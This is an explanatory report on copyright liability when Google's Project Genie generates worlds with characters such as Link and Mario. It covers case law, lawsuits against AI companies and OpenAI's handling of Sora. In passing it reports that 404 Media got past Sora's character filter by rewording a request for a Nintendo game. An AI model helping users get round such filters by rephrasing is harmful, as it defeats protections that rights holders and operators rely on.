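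These figures are second-hand, and the $40 million is what Google might pay, not an agreed price. MediaPost also doesn't distinguish between permission to train a model on films and permission to let users generate the characters in them. Google could buy the right to generate Elsa without settling Disney's complaint that it had already copied *Frozen* to train its models. The commentary does not mention Project Genie, so it is unclear whether a licence would let subscribers walk around as Elsa or only make pictures and videos of her.

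Still, the reported talks suggest Google saw some value in having permission, whether or not it thought the law required it. They also suggest the two sides were closer to negotiating a price than to going to trial.

Disney has never objected in principle to AI models drawing its characters. On 9 November 2026, it announced that it would work with Adobe's Firefly Foundry on generative models tailored to its own properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). The companies described the models as "human-centered and artist-led". Such a model may well draw Elsa better than Gemini does, but Disney has a say in who uses it and for what.

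### Nintendo

Nintendo has the strongest reason to object to Project Genie, because the best-documented worlds contain its characters. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, took questions from investors on 3 February 2026, five days after the launch. Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026* (2026) summarizes ten questions, none of which mentions AI, Google or Project Genie. Investors mostly asked about memory prices and sales of the Switch 2 console.

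We can infer little from this about what Nintendo thought. Investors chose the questions, and Nintendo's edited summary covers only the main ones. An investor may have asked about Project Genie and received an answer that Nintendo left out. But Nintendo did not use the occasion to publish a complaint.

When an investor asked how Nintendo would use films and other video to increase the value of its characters, Furukawa said the company wanted to concentrate first on two films, *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie* and a live-action *Legend of Zelda* due in 2027, and that he could not say anything about others. Nintendo decides when Link appears on screen and who makes the film. An unfiltered Project Genie would weaken that control by letting anyone with access put Link on screen without permission, even if Nintendo never loses a game sale as a result.

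In October 2025, a Japanese politician claimed that Nintendo was lobbying the government over generative AI. Nintendo denied this in a post on X and added that it would continue to take "necessary actions" against infringement of its intellectual property, whether or not generative AI was involved. It also has a long record of acting against free fan games. In 2016, it got *AM2R*, a remake of *Metroid II*, removed from download sites within days of the game's release.

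The October statement leaves unclear whom Nintendo would pursue over a Project Genie world. The notices over Mario pictures made with Grok targeted users' posts on X. *AM2R* differs from a Genie world because its makers built the game themselves, whereas a subscriber who types "Link" does very little of the building. Nintendo could therefore decide that Google is the better target, but Google is a far larger company, and Nintendo could not end that dispute with a takedown notice.

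### Take-Two and the fall in share prices

Asked about Project Genie within days of its launch, Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, called it "a great sign of things to come" and "an opportunity, not a problem" in an interview for The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO*. He said Take-Two had hundreds of AI pilots and implementations under way, and that better tools would help its teams.

Strauss Zelnick, the chief executive of Take-Two, thought investors were confusing tools with entertainment. People use tools to make games, he said, but the tools will not become entertainment by themselves. Karl Slatoff, the company's president, made a similar point when he told investors that Genie was not a game engine. Both were responding to the worry that people might soon generate something like *Grand Theft Auto* instead of buying it.

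Neither remark addresses whether a generated world copies *Grand Theft Auto*. The Game Business does not report that anyone asked Zelnick about copying, and his enthusiasm does not amount to permission to use Take-Two's characters. A publisher can want AI tools for its own artists and still object when strangers use them to imitate its games. Take-Two may have done so, if GTA BOOM is right that the company had clips removed from X.

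Zelnick also had a reason to reassure investors, because Take-Two's shares had fallen 12% since the Friday after the launch.

The fall in share prices was about competition too. ScreenHub, citing Bloomberg, listed Unity, Roblox and the Polish developer CD Projekt alongside Take-Two among the companies whose shares fell. Unity sells software for making games, and Roblox runs a platform where users build and play them. Fear that people would make games without Unity or Roblox would explain why investors sold those shares, but fear of copied characters would not, since neither company depends mainly on famous characters. The games reporter Jason Schreier thought even the fear of competition was mistaken, and said the market did not understand how video games are made.

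### Sega, Square Enix and the film studios

ScreenHub wrote that game companies appeared "far less enthusiastic" about Project Genie than Google was, but it did not quote any of them. Zelnick's interview is a clear exception. ScreenHub named Sega, which owns Shadow the Hedgehog, among the companies whose characters people were exploiting. The writer, not Sega, predicted further challenges as the technology advanced.

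Square Enix, which makes *Kingdom Hearts* and owns Cloud Strife, was among the Japanese studios that had already objected to OpenAI's use of their work to train its video tool, Sora. The Content Overseas Distribution Association, a Japanese trade body, argued that OpenAI's offer to let owners opt out still allowed the company to train on their work without permission, according to HotHardware.

The same argument would apply to Google if it trained Genie 3 on recordings of *Kingdom Hearts* without permission, but the letter to OpenAI was not a complaint about Project Genie. Square Enix may also have benefited from Disney's letter without sending one of its own. When the app blocked Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* world, it kept out Square Enix's Cloud as well as Disney's Donald Duck.

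Warner Bros., the studio behind the Harry Potter films, is one of the companies suing the image generator Midjourney over AI-generated characters. Its connection to Project Genie is much weaker, resting mostly on the name one user gave to a clip.

On 20 February 2026, three weeks after Project Genie opened, the film studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, sent a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The letter alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement" involving ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0. It was the first such letter that the association had sent to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Google therefore had not received one from the association by then.

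The association may have had several reasons to start with ByteDance. It represents film studios, while the best-documented Project Genie worlds imitated games. By launch day, Google was also blocking at least some Disney characters, and only subscribers to its most expensive plan could use the app.

### Did anyone have clips removed?

The most direct action reported over Project Genie is the removal of clips from social media. ScreenHub's headline said the app was "already sparking copyright takedowns". Its article was more tentative, saying that there "does appear to be an ongoing push" to remove infringing material and that copyright holders were taking down some clips, although many were still online.

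It does not name any copyright holders, give the number of clips that disappeared, or identify an example. It also does not explain how the writer knew why the clips had disappeared. A website may leave a notice when it removes a post at a rights holder's request, but posts also disappear when users delete them or a site suspends an account.

The YouTube removals in December are much better documented, because the notice on each page identified Disney as the claimant. For Project Genie, the nearest equivalent is GTA BOOM's report, which named a company, Take-Two, and a website, X. It makes ScreenHub's account more believable but doesn't fully confirm it, because GTA BOOM is a fan site and was describing only apparent copyright claims over *Grand Theft Auto* clips. ScreenHub named Shadow, Link and Mario, but its article does not show that Sega or Nintendo asked for any removals.

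Rights holders probably had a few clips removed. Sending a notice takes little effort, and Nintendo had done so over AI pictures of Mario two years earlier. A copy of one notice would confirm this by identifying the sender, the work and the post. Without one, the evidence supports only "some" removals, and there is little to support the wave of takedowns that the headline suggests.

Even a successful takedown would have had a limited effect. A website can remove a post because the sender of a notice believes it infringes, without any court deciding whether it does. ScreenHub also expected an "uphill battle", because users could make new clips faster than companies could find them. Takedowns also make it harder to establish what the app produced in January, because clips with the most recognisable characters are the most likely to disappear.

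### Has anyone sued over Project Genie?

ScreenHub reported takedowns but no lawsuit, and the accounts of Disney's dispute with Google do not describe a suit over Project Genie either. ScreenHub published its article soon after the launch, however, so it cannot show whether anyone had sued by December 2026.

The film studios' best-known case against an AI image company is still the one against Midjourney. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were asking a California court not to narrow it, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The outcome could affect whether they or Nintendo think it is worth suing Google, and they have time to wait for it. US law generally gives a copyright owner three years to sue after an infringement, so Nintendo has until about the end of January 2029 to bring a claim over the worlds Peters made.

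## Would a generated world infringe copyright, and who would be liable?

On launch day, Kotaku asked how Peters's Nintendo worlds could be legal and answered, "The short answer is that it isn't, and Project Genie knows it isn't." Under US law, Kotaku is probably right about most videos that users post online. It is less clear whether a minute of private play infringes copyright, and Kotaku's answer doesn't settle whether the user, Google or both broke the law.

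Suppose a subscriber asks for a young swordsman with pointed ears, a blue tunic and a paraglider, standing on a green cliff. The subscriber doesn't name the character, but anyone who has played *Breath of the Wild* would recognize Link in the preview image. The subscriber clicks "Next", runs and glides for 60 seconds, downloads the video and posts it on X. Nintendo has not given him or Google permission.

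### Is Link protected, and is this Link?

Courts in California, where Google is based, use a test from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015) to decide whether copyright protects a character. Mark Towle sold replicas of the Batmobile, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the car was a protected character. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities and be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears. It must also be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression, so a magician in ordinary magician's clothes doesn't qualify.

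Nintendo has drawn Link since 1986, so he has physical qualities. His consistency is less clear, because he wore green for most of the series, wears blue in *Breath of the Wild*, and was a big-eyed cartoon child in *The Wind Waker* (2002). In 2020 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, partly because their looks and names had changed so much between versions. The Batmobile's design had changed too, but it kept enough of its bat-like look and gadgets to qualify for protection. Link is much closer to the Batmobile, since players recognise his ears, fair hair, sword and shield in every game.

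Link's particular combination of features distinguishes him from the stock fantasy swordsman with pointed ears. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that a California judge cited *Towle* in a 2026 suit against the AI company MiniMax and found that dozens of the film studios' well-known characters met the standard. Link would almost certainly meet it too.

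Nintendo would then have to show that the figure in the video is substantially similar to Link. The Ninth Circuit uses a two-part test. A court first sets aside elements anyone may use, such as swords, cliffs and gliding, and compares the specific expression that remains, such as the face, the hair and the cut of the tunic. A jury then decides whether an ordinary audience would find the overall impression similar. Nintendo could probably satisfy both parts for Peters's Zelda world. A claim over a clip of a city street captioned "GTA 6" might fail the first part, because little would remain after the court set aside the cars and buildings.

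Leaving out Link's name would not help the subscriber. In 1995 a California court stopped Honda from showing a commercial in which an unnamed hero used a Honda to escape a villain, because the hero was too much like James Bond.

### Can a world that nobody saves be a copy?

The right to reproduce a work covers only "copies", and a copy must be fixed, meaning stable enough for people to perceive it for a period of "more than transitory duration". The video on the subscriber's computer clearly meets this definition, but a frame that stays on the screen for 42 milliseconds might not.

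The leading case on whether briefly stored data counts as a copy is *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008), from the federal appeals court in New York. Cablevision ran a video recorder for its customers on its own computers, and pieces of each programme passed through a temporary memory for at most 1.2 seconds. The court held that this was too short to create a copy. If Google's computers generated each frame, sent it and immediately deleted it, Google could make the same argument.

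But Genie 3 can use frames from up to a minute earlier, which is 50 times as long as Cablevision's buffer held any data. It may store them as compressed numbers instead of pictures, but something can be a copy even if people need a machine to view it. The app must also keep enough of the session to offer a download afterwards, and Google saves sessions with a user's account for up to 72 hours even when history is off. If those records include the video, Google has a copy of the Link world whether or not the subscriber downloads it.

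The preview image is a simpler problem for Google. It stays on the screen while the user decides whether to enter, so a fixed picture of Link exists before the world begins.

Nintendo could also argue that the live world is a derivative work, which may not have to be fixed to infringe. In 1976, a House committee reporting on the present Copyright Act wrote that even an unrecorded, improvised performance could infringe the right to make derivative works. But Nintendo lost on this point in *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), which concerned the Game Genie, a device unrelated to Google that fitted between a game cartridge and the console. It replaced small pieces of data as the game ran, for example to give Mario extra lives, without changing the cartridge. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the altered game was not a derivative work because the changes had no "concrete or permanent form".

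Galoob's customers already had Nintendo's game, however, and the device could not draw anything without it. Project Genie supplies its own pictures of Link to people who may never have bought a Zelda game. A court would probably not extend *Galoob* that far.

The Ninth Circuit limited *Galoob* six years later in *Micro Star v. FormGen*. Micro Star had sold a disc of 300 levels that players had built for the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files contained no artwork, only detailed instructions about which of the game's own pictures to put where. The court held that those instructions gave the new levels a permanent form, and that the levels were unauthorised sequels to Duke's adventures.

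A saved prompt is like such a file in that it contains no pictures and the app uses it to make a world. But a level file produces the same corridor every time, while the same prompt in Project Genie can produce a different cliff or a different swordsman. A prompt alone is therefore probably too vague to be a derivative work. The downloaded video records a particular Link on a particular cliff, so someone who keeps it could not rely on *Galoob* or *Cablevision*.

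### Could fair use cover it?

To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of that work the user took, and the effect on the original's market. Link is a creative work and the video shows all of him, so the second and third factors favour Nintendo. The purpose and the market effect would probably decide the case.

Some good precedents support the legality of private play. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could record broadcast television on Sony's Betamax video recorder and watch it later without the broadcasters' permission. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* identifies this as one of two lawful uses that protected Sony from liability for selling the recorder. In *Galoob*, the Ninth Circuit added that players who altered their games at home would have been making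 fair use of them anyway.

In both cases, though, people were changing how they watched or played something they had received lawfully. Television viewers could already watch the programmes free of charge, and Galoob's customers generally had the games. Our subscriber gets a new version of Link without having paid Nintendo for a game that features him.

One minute of slow, silent gliding won't replace a sale of *Breath of the Wild*, but courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and whether the owner is losing licence fees. Disney's licence to OpenAI and Google's reported talks with studios suggest that companies will pay for the right to generate characters. Courts generally count only markets that exist or are likely to develop, because otherwise any unpaid use could count as a lost fee and the reasoning would be circular. A court could rule either way on private play,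 but it may never have to, because Nintendo would rarely find out about it.

Posting the video on X makes the fair use defence much harder. The subscriber is now showing Link to the public to entertain people, much as Nintendo does. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that giving a work a new meaning or look doesn't by itself make a use fair. Putting Link in a new place probably wouldn't be enough either. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence from a publisher that had combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*.

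Parody has a better chance if it makes fun of the original. Players of Zelda games routinely walk into strangers' houses and smash their pots. A clip in which a homeowner has Link arrested would comment on the games, and it would have to show a recognisable Link to make the joke. A clip of Link dancing in a supermarket might be just as funny, but it would need a better reason for using Link rather than another character.

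Peters probably has the strongest defence of anyone who made a Nintendo world. US law lists criticism, comment and news reporting as examples of fair use, and his short clips showed readers what Google's product could do. A written description would have been weaker evidence. But his defence would not automatically cover Google for generating the same pictures.

### Did the subscriber make the copy, or did Google?

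Someone who directly infringes copyright is liable even if they meant no harm. But courts require "volitional conduct", meaning the defendant must have done more to cause the copying than own a machine that someone else used. The subscriber and Google could each argue that the other caused the copying.

Google's best precedent is another part of *Cablevision*. The court held that customers who pressed "record" made the lasting copies, even though Cablevision owned the recorder and kept it on its premises. It compared the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. Our subscriber typed the prompt, clicked "Next" and pressed the keys, and Google's computers responded automatically. Diego Rivas's comment that the app was designed to follow prompts fits this argument, although he was not making a legal one. Olshan's *The Future of Copyrights and AI* says that Midjourney similarly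 describes its image generator as producing images "in response to user instructions".

A judge has treated users as the possible infringers in a case about AI text. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein found that news publishers' examples of ChatGPT's output supported "a plausible inference of copyright infringement by third parties", as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported. He was deciding whether OpenAI might be liable for its users' infringement, so he did not rule out that OpenAI itself had infringed.

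Nintendo could answer that Genie differs from a photocopier, which needs an original to copy. Cablevision's customer chose an existing programme and received an exact copy of it. Our subscriber had no picture of Link and typed about 20 words. Google's models supplied the face, the tunic and the way the figure runs. In Peters's world, the paraglider opened without his pressing a button for it. According to Loeb & Loeb, the studios made the same argument against MiniMax, saying its videos contained "extensive nuance and detail" that the prompts had not specified.

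The US Copyright Office's view of authorship gives Nintendo some further support. In January 2025 the office concluded that people who only write prompts generally don't control the result enough to be its authors. It would be odd to say that the subscriber controlled the picture too little to be its author but enough to be the only person who copied Link. This doesn't defeat Google's argument, though, because someone who uses a photocopier makes the copy without being its author.

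Who is liable may depend on how the character got into the world. If the subscriber uploads Nintendo's artwork of Link, he has chosen the original, and Google's system is more like a photocopier. If he types "Link", he chooses the character but Google's models generate the image. If he asks for a stout plumber and gets Mario, he hasn't chosen Mario. Calling him the copier in that case would make him liable for a picture he didn't ask for, so a court would probably prefer to hold Google responsible.

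A court could also hold both the user and Google responsible, since one act of copying can have two direct infringers. The Ninth Circuit has said that a website operator may be a direct infringer if it selects the material or exercises control beyond generally running the site. Google chose the training data and decides which characters to block. It is debatable whether this counts as selecting Link, because Google may never have made a decision about him.

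Two cases outside AI suggest that a company isn't shielded from liability for its automated service just because a customer starts the process. Aereo streamed television to its subscribers, each from a separate copy. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo was itself performing the programmes publicly, even though it streamed nothing until a subscriber clicked. However, Aereo sent the same programmes to many people, while each Project Genie session is new and goes to one person. McDermott (2026), in *Judge Says Amazon Must Face Direct and Vicarious Copyright Claims*, reports that an Ohio judge ruled in October 2026 that Amazon must face trial on claims of direct and vicarious infringement over Merch on Demand, its service for printing designs on products such as T-shirts. Like Google, Amazon runs a service that makes things at other people's request, but it prints designs that sellers upload,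 whereas Google's model generates the images.

Whether Google or the subscriber makes the Link world also affects fair use. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that a commercial copy shop could not rely on its student customers' educational purpose when it made their course packs. A court would consider Google's commercial purpose and the combined effect of all such worlds if Google is the maker, but would consider one person playing at home if the subscriber is.

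### Secondary liability after *Cox*

If the subscriber is the only direct infringer, Nintendo could still try to hold Google liable for his infringement. US courts recognise two forms of this secondary liability. A party is contributorily liable if it intentionally helps someone else infringe, and vicariously liable if it profits from infringement it could have stopped.

| | Direct | Contributory | Vicarious |
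|---|---|---|---|
| What Nintendo would have to show | Google itself copied or publicly showed Link | Google induced infringement or tailored the app to it | Google could supervise the infringement and profited directly from it |
| Google's knowledge | Not required, but can increase damages | Not enough by itself | Not required |
| Google's filters | May suggest that Google controls the output | Suggest that Google did not intend infringement | Suggest that Google can supervise it |
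| Subscription fees | Make Google's use commercial, which weakens fair use | Weak evidence of intent | Help Nintendo only if infringement attracts subscribers |

The U.S. Supreme Court greatly narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about subscribers' accounts being used to share music illegally. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement over about two years. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but all nine justices sided with Cox.

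Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider must have intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Google was among the companies that filed a brief supporting Cox.

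Under this rule, Google would not become contributorily liable for the next Link world just because Nintendo had sent it letters about Link, however many it sent. Project Genie isn't tailored to infringement, because people can also use it to make noninfringing worlds, such as marshmallow castles. Google isn't known to have advertised the app with Nintendo's characters. The closest thing to encouragement is its suggestion of an unnamed "comic book hero".

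Missing filters would add some support to a case that already had evidence that a company encouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court counted two file-sharing companies' failure to develop filters against them, along with their reliance on advertising and their pursuit of users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service. It cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough alone. Google's incomplete filters are even weaker evidence, since Google was blocking some characters on launch day.

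Google's position differs from Cox's, though, because Google receives the prompt and generates every frame, while Cox supplied a connection and could not tell which person in a household was using it. Ochoa, a law professor, criticises the majority for overlooking the difference between selling a product, as Sony did with the Betamax, and running a service with a continuing relationship to its users. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept open liability for aiding and abetting, which can sometimes rest on what a company knew when it acted. Her approach would suit a claim against a company that receives a prompt naming Link and generates the character, but only two justices supported it.

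AI companies have already benefited from the majority's rule. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Stein refused to let The Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement, according to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He found they had not shown good cause to change their complaints, which isn't a ruling that the new theories were wrong.

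Nintendo might have a stronger claim for vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not review in *Cox*. Google can control what the app generates, as it showed when it stopped Peters from making more *Super Mario 64* worlds.

Profit is harder to prove. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. Google AI Ultra also has a flat fee and includes many other products. A Link world may even cost Google money, since Google has to pay for the computing. In the Ninth Circuit, Nintendo could try to prove that the chance to play with its characters attracted subscribers. Social media posts about Zelda worlds would be some evidence, but evidence that people subscribed for that reason would be much better.

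Kotaku cites the Mario refusal as evidence that Project Genie "knows" its worlds are illegal. The refusal shows that Google saw a risk or had received a complaint, but a company can block something lawful to avoid a dispute. US evidence rules generally don't allow a later precaution to be used as proof of earlier wrongdoing, because that would discourage precautions. They do allow it as proof of control if the defendant disputes having control. Nintendo might therefore be able to use the refusal to support the vicarious liability claim, but not to prove that Google knew the worlds were illegal.

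Secondary liability also requires a direct infringement by somebody else. If the subscriber's private play is fair use, Google can't be secondarily liable for it. The remaining possible infringement would be the post on X, which Google neither made nor hosts. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's protection from damages was written for online services that transmit, temporarily store, host or link to material. It would fit X, which hosts the user's post, much better than a service that itself draws Link.

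### What would be at stake?

US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The maximum would be the same for one world copied from *Breath of the Wild* as for 10,000. A court order to keep Link out of the app could cost more than that, because Google would have to catch descriptions and uploads as well as his name.

The financial risk is greater for the subscriber. Statutory damages usually start at $750 per work, and he would also have to pay a lawyer. If he posted another clip after receiving a warning about Link, Nintendo could more easily argue that he infringed wilfully. Letters from Nintendo would also make wilfulness easier to argue in a direct claim against Google, though after *Cox* they would do little to support a contributory claim.

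### The suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

Two suits in California are the closest tests of these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that the studios focused on the pictures and videos that users generate, while most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, after writing to the company and pointing out that other AI developers had adopted measures against copying. According to the complaint, as reported by eWeek, Midjourney told Disney it was reviewing the letter and didn't answer Universal. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September, and the court has combined the cases.

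In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*. It argued that no evidence showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* does not rule out claims over intentionally promoting infringement, Law360 reported. The motion was still pending in mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins it, the studios can still pursue their direct infringement claim, which matters more for Google.

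The parties are still collecting evidence. An order of 29 September requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The copy must include captions, which could show whether Midjourney's model learned to connect names such as "Elsa" with pictures of her.

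Midjourney also wanted evidence from the studios. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that in June the court refused to make Disney hand over the prompts that had not produced material for its complaint. Those prompts would have helped to show how easily the model produces Disney's characters. A complaint full of successful pictures, like a social media feed full of successful Genie worlds, doesn't show how often attempts fail. According to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, the court allowed limited evidence about market harm and technological safeguards, so filters may become an issue in the case.

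The suit against MiniMax, a Chinese company that runs the video generator Hailuo AI, has produced a more substantial ruling. On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case, writing that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). Pictures generated by the studios' own lawyers were enough to support the claim about outputs at this stage.

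MiniMax also promoted copying far more than Google has. It called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it with the studios' characters, according to Loeb & Loeb. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax allegedly sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". The contributory claim survived because of this advertising. Nintendo could not simply reuse that part of the argument against Google, which has not advertised Project Genie in a comparable way.

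The direct claim against MiniMax doesn't depend on advertising, so it is more useful to Nintendo. But a judge who refuses to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only that they could win. Judge Blumenfeld has not found that MiniMax infringed, and it is still undecided in both suits whether the user or the company makes a generated picture.

In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The ruling is not binding in the United States, but it shows that a court can treat the service as the infringer even when a user typed the prompt.

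### Was it lawful to train the model?

If Genie 3's training data included videos of Nintendo's games, Google may have copied Nintendo's work during training. Whether that copying was lawful is a separate question from whether a generated world infringes, because a lawfully trained model could still produce an infringing Link, and the training could be unlawful even if the model never generates him.

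The first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using summaries of legal points from the company's legal research service, Westlaw, to build a competing one. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, treats the decision as a warning to companies like Google. Authors Alliance criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

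The warning from the ROSS case is real but limited. ROSS's tool did not generate anything new, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes, and it served the same purpose as Westlaw. A model that can generate almost any landscape is a much less direct substitute for a Zelda game. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in California.

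Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its model on books it had bought (Wallis, 2025), but he did not excuse its library of pirated books. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He added that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

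Neither case involved a model that gave users recognisable copies of the authors' work. Alsup pointed out that the authors had not alleged this, and Meta's model could reproduce no more than about 50 words of any of the books. Peters's videos would make Google's case harder, because they show a model producing the characters that Nintendo would say Google copied. Nintendo would still need to find out what was in the training data.

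### Japan and Europe

Japan, Nintendo's home country, gives developers more freedom but is in some ways stricter with users. Its copyright law allows companies to copy works for data analysis without permission, unless they aim to enjoy the works' expression or the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. But the ordinary infringement rules apply to outputs, and Japan has no general fair use defence. It does have an exception for private copying, so a subscriber in Tokyo may be able to keep his video of Link but not post it.

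European courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics in their parameters, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when simple prompts made the models reproduce the lyrics. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The London approach matters more to Project Genie's present users, since the app is available in the United Kingdom but not in Germany. Under the Munich approach, Nintendo could argue that a model that reliably draws Link contains a copy of him before a subscriber asks for one.

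## How have other AI companies handled the same problem?

While courts work out who is liable when AI generates a copyrighted character, AI companies have to decide how to handle requests for one. When Project Genie opened, Google blocked some Disney characters but still allowed Nintendo's Link. Four months earlier, OpenAI had launched a video app that allowed copyrighted characters unless rights holders objected, but it backed away from that policy within days.

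### Sora 2 and the opt-out

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an invitation-only app called Sora that made short videos from users' typed descriptions. Copyrighted characters were allowed by default, so SpongeBob could appear until his owner asked OpenAI to block him. OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about this opt-out policy.

Opting out took a lot of work. Rights holders could not ask OpenAI to block all their works at once. They had to fill in a form and name specific characters or flag particular videos (Barkin, 2025, *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*). The owners of Pokémon would have had to list more than 1,000 creatures.

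Sora 2 would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, so OpenAI was already running an opt-in system for faces when it chose an opt-out system for characters. Faces are easier to handle because a person who consents supplies a recording of themselves, while nobody has reference pictures for every character.

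The app quickly filled with clips of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, according to Cartoon Brew. Users also made clips of Mario and Pikachu. MPR News (2025) described one video in which SpongeBob gave a speech as a dictator and another in which he cooked illicit drugs.

On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in *Sora update #1* that the company would give rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", including the option to keep their characters out altogether. He also promised to try sharing revenue with those who let users generate their characters.

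Axios describes this as a switch to opt-in, but Altman called the new controls "similar to" the opt-in system for faces. He said they would come "soon" and warned that some videos would still get through. 404 Media got one through by rewording its request for a Nintendo game.

He also wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before the launch, so the opt-out was deliberate. Creative Bloq found his surprise at the rights holders' reaction implausible.

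The promise did not satisfy Hollywood. Three days later, Charles Rivkin said in the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that OpenAI, rather than rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement on Sora 2. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, expected many of the users' cartoon videos to infringe. He said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was "opening itself up to quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

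Altman had praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" in his post, but Japanese companies also objected. The Content Overseas Distribution Association, or CODA (2025), wrote to OpenAI on 27 October that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a company can't escape liability by offering to stop when somebody objects.

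Requiring opt-in for characters would not address CODA's other objection, which was to training without permission. CODA has a stronger case against the videos than against the training, because Japan allows a good deal of copying for data analysis. CODA said only that the training "may" infringe copyright where a model reproduces specific works.

### The Disney licence that came to nothing

On 11 December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars to OpenAI for three years. The deal was the first big test of Altman's idea that rights holders would want to take part. Disney also planned to stream a selection of users' videos on Disney+, buy a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and become a major customer.

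Disney's licence to OpenAI covered animated and creature characters but not actors' likenesses or voices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). A user could have put Woody from *Toy Story* in a video, but not with Tom Hanks's voice.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. OpenAI and Disney then began winding down their partnership. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that they had never finalised the deal and that no money had changed hands. Sora's users therefore probably never got the licensed characters. OpenAI had published a guide to using Sora safely the day before the announcement, and Disney's Sora team heard about the closure shortly after a joint meeting with OpenAI. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the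 Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the last day for developers who had built Sora into their own software.

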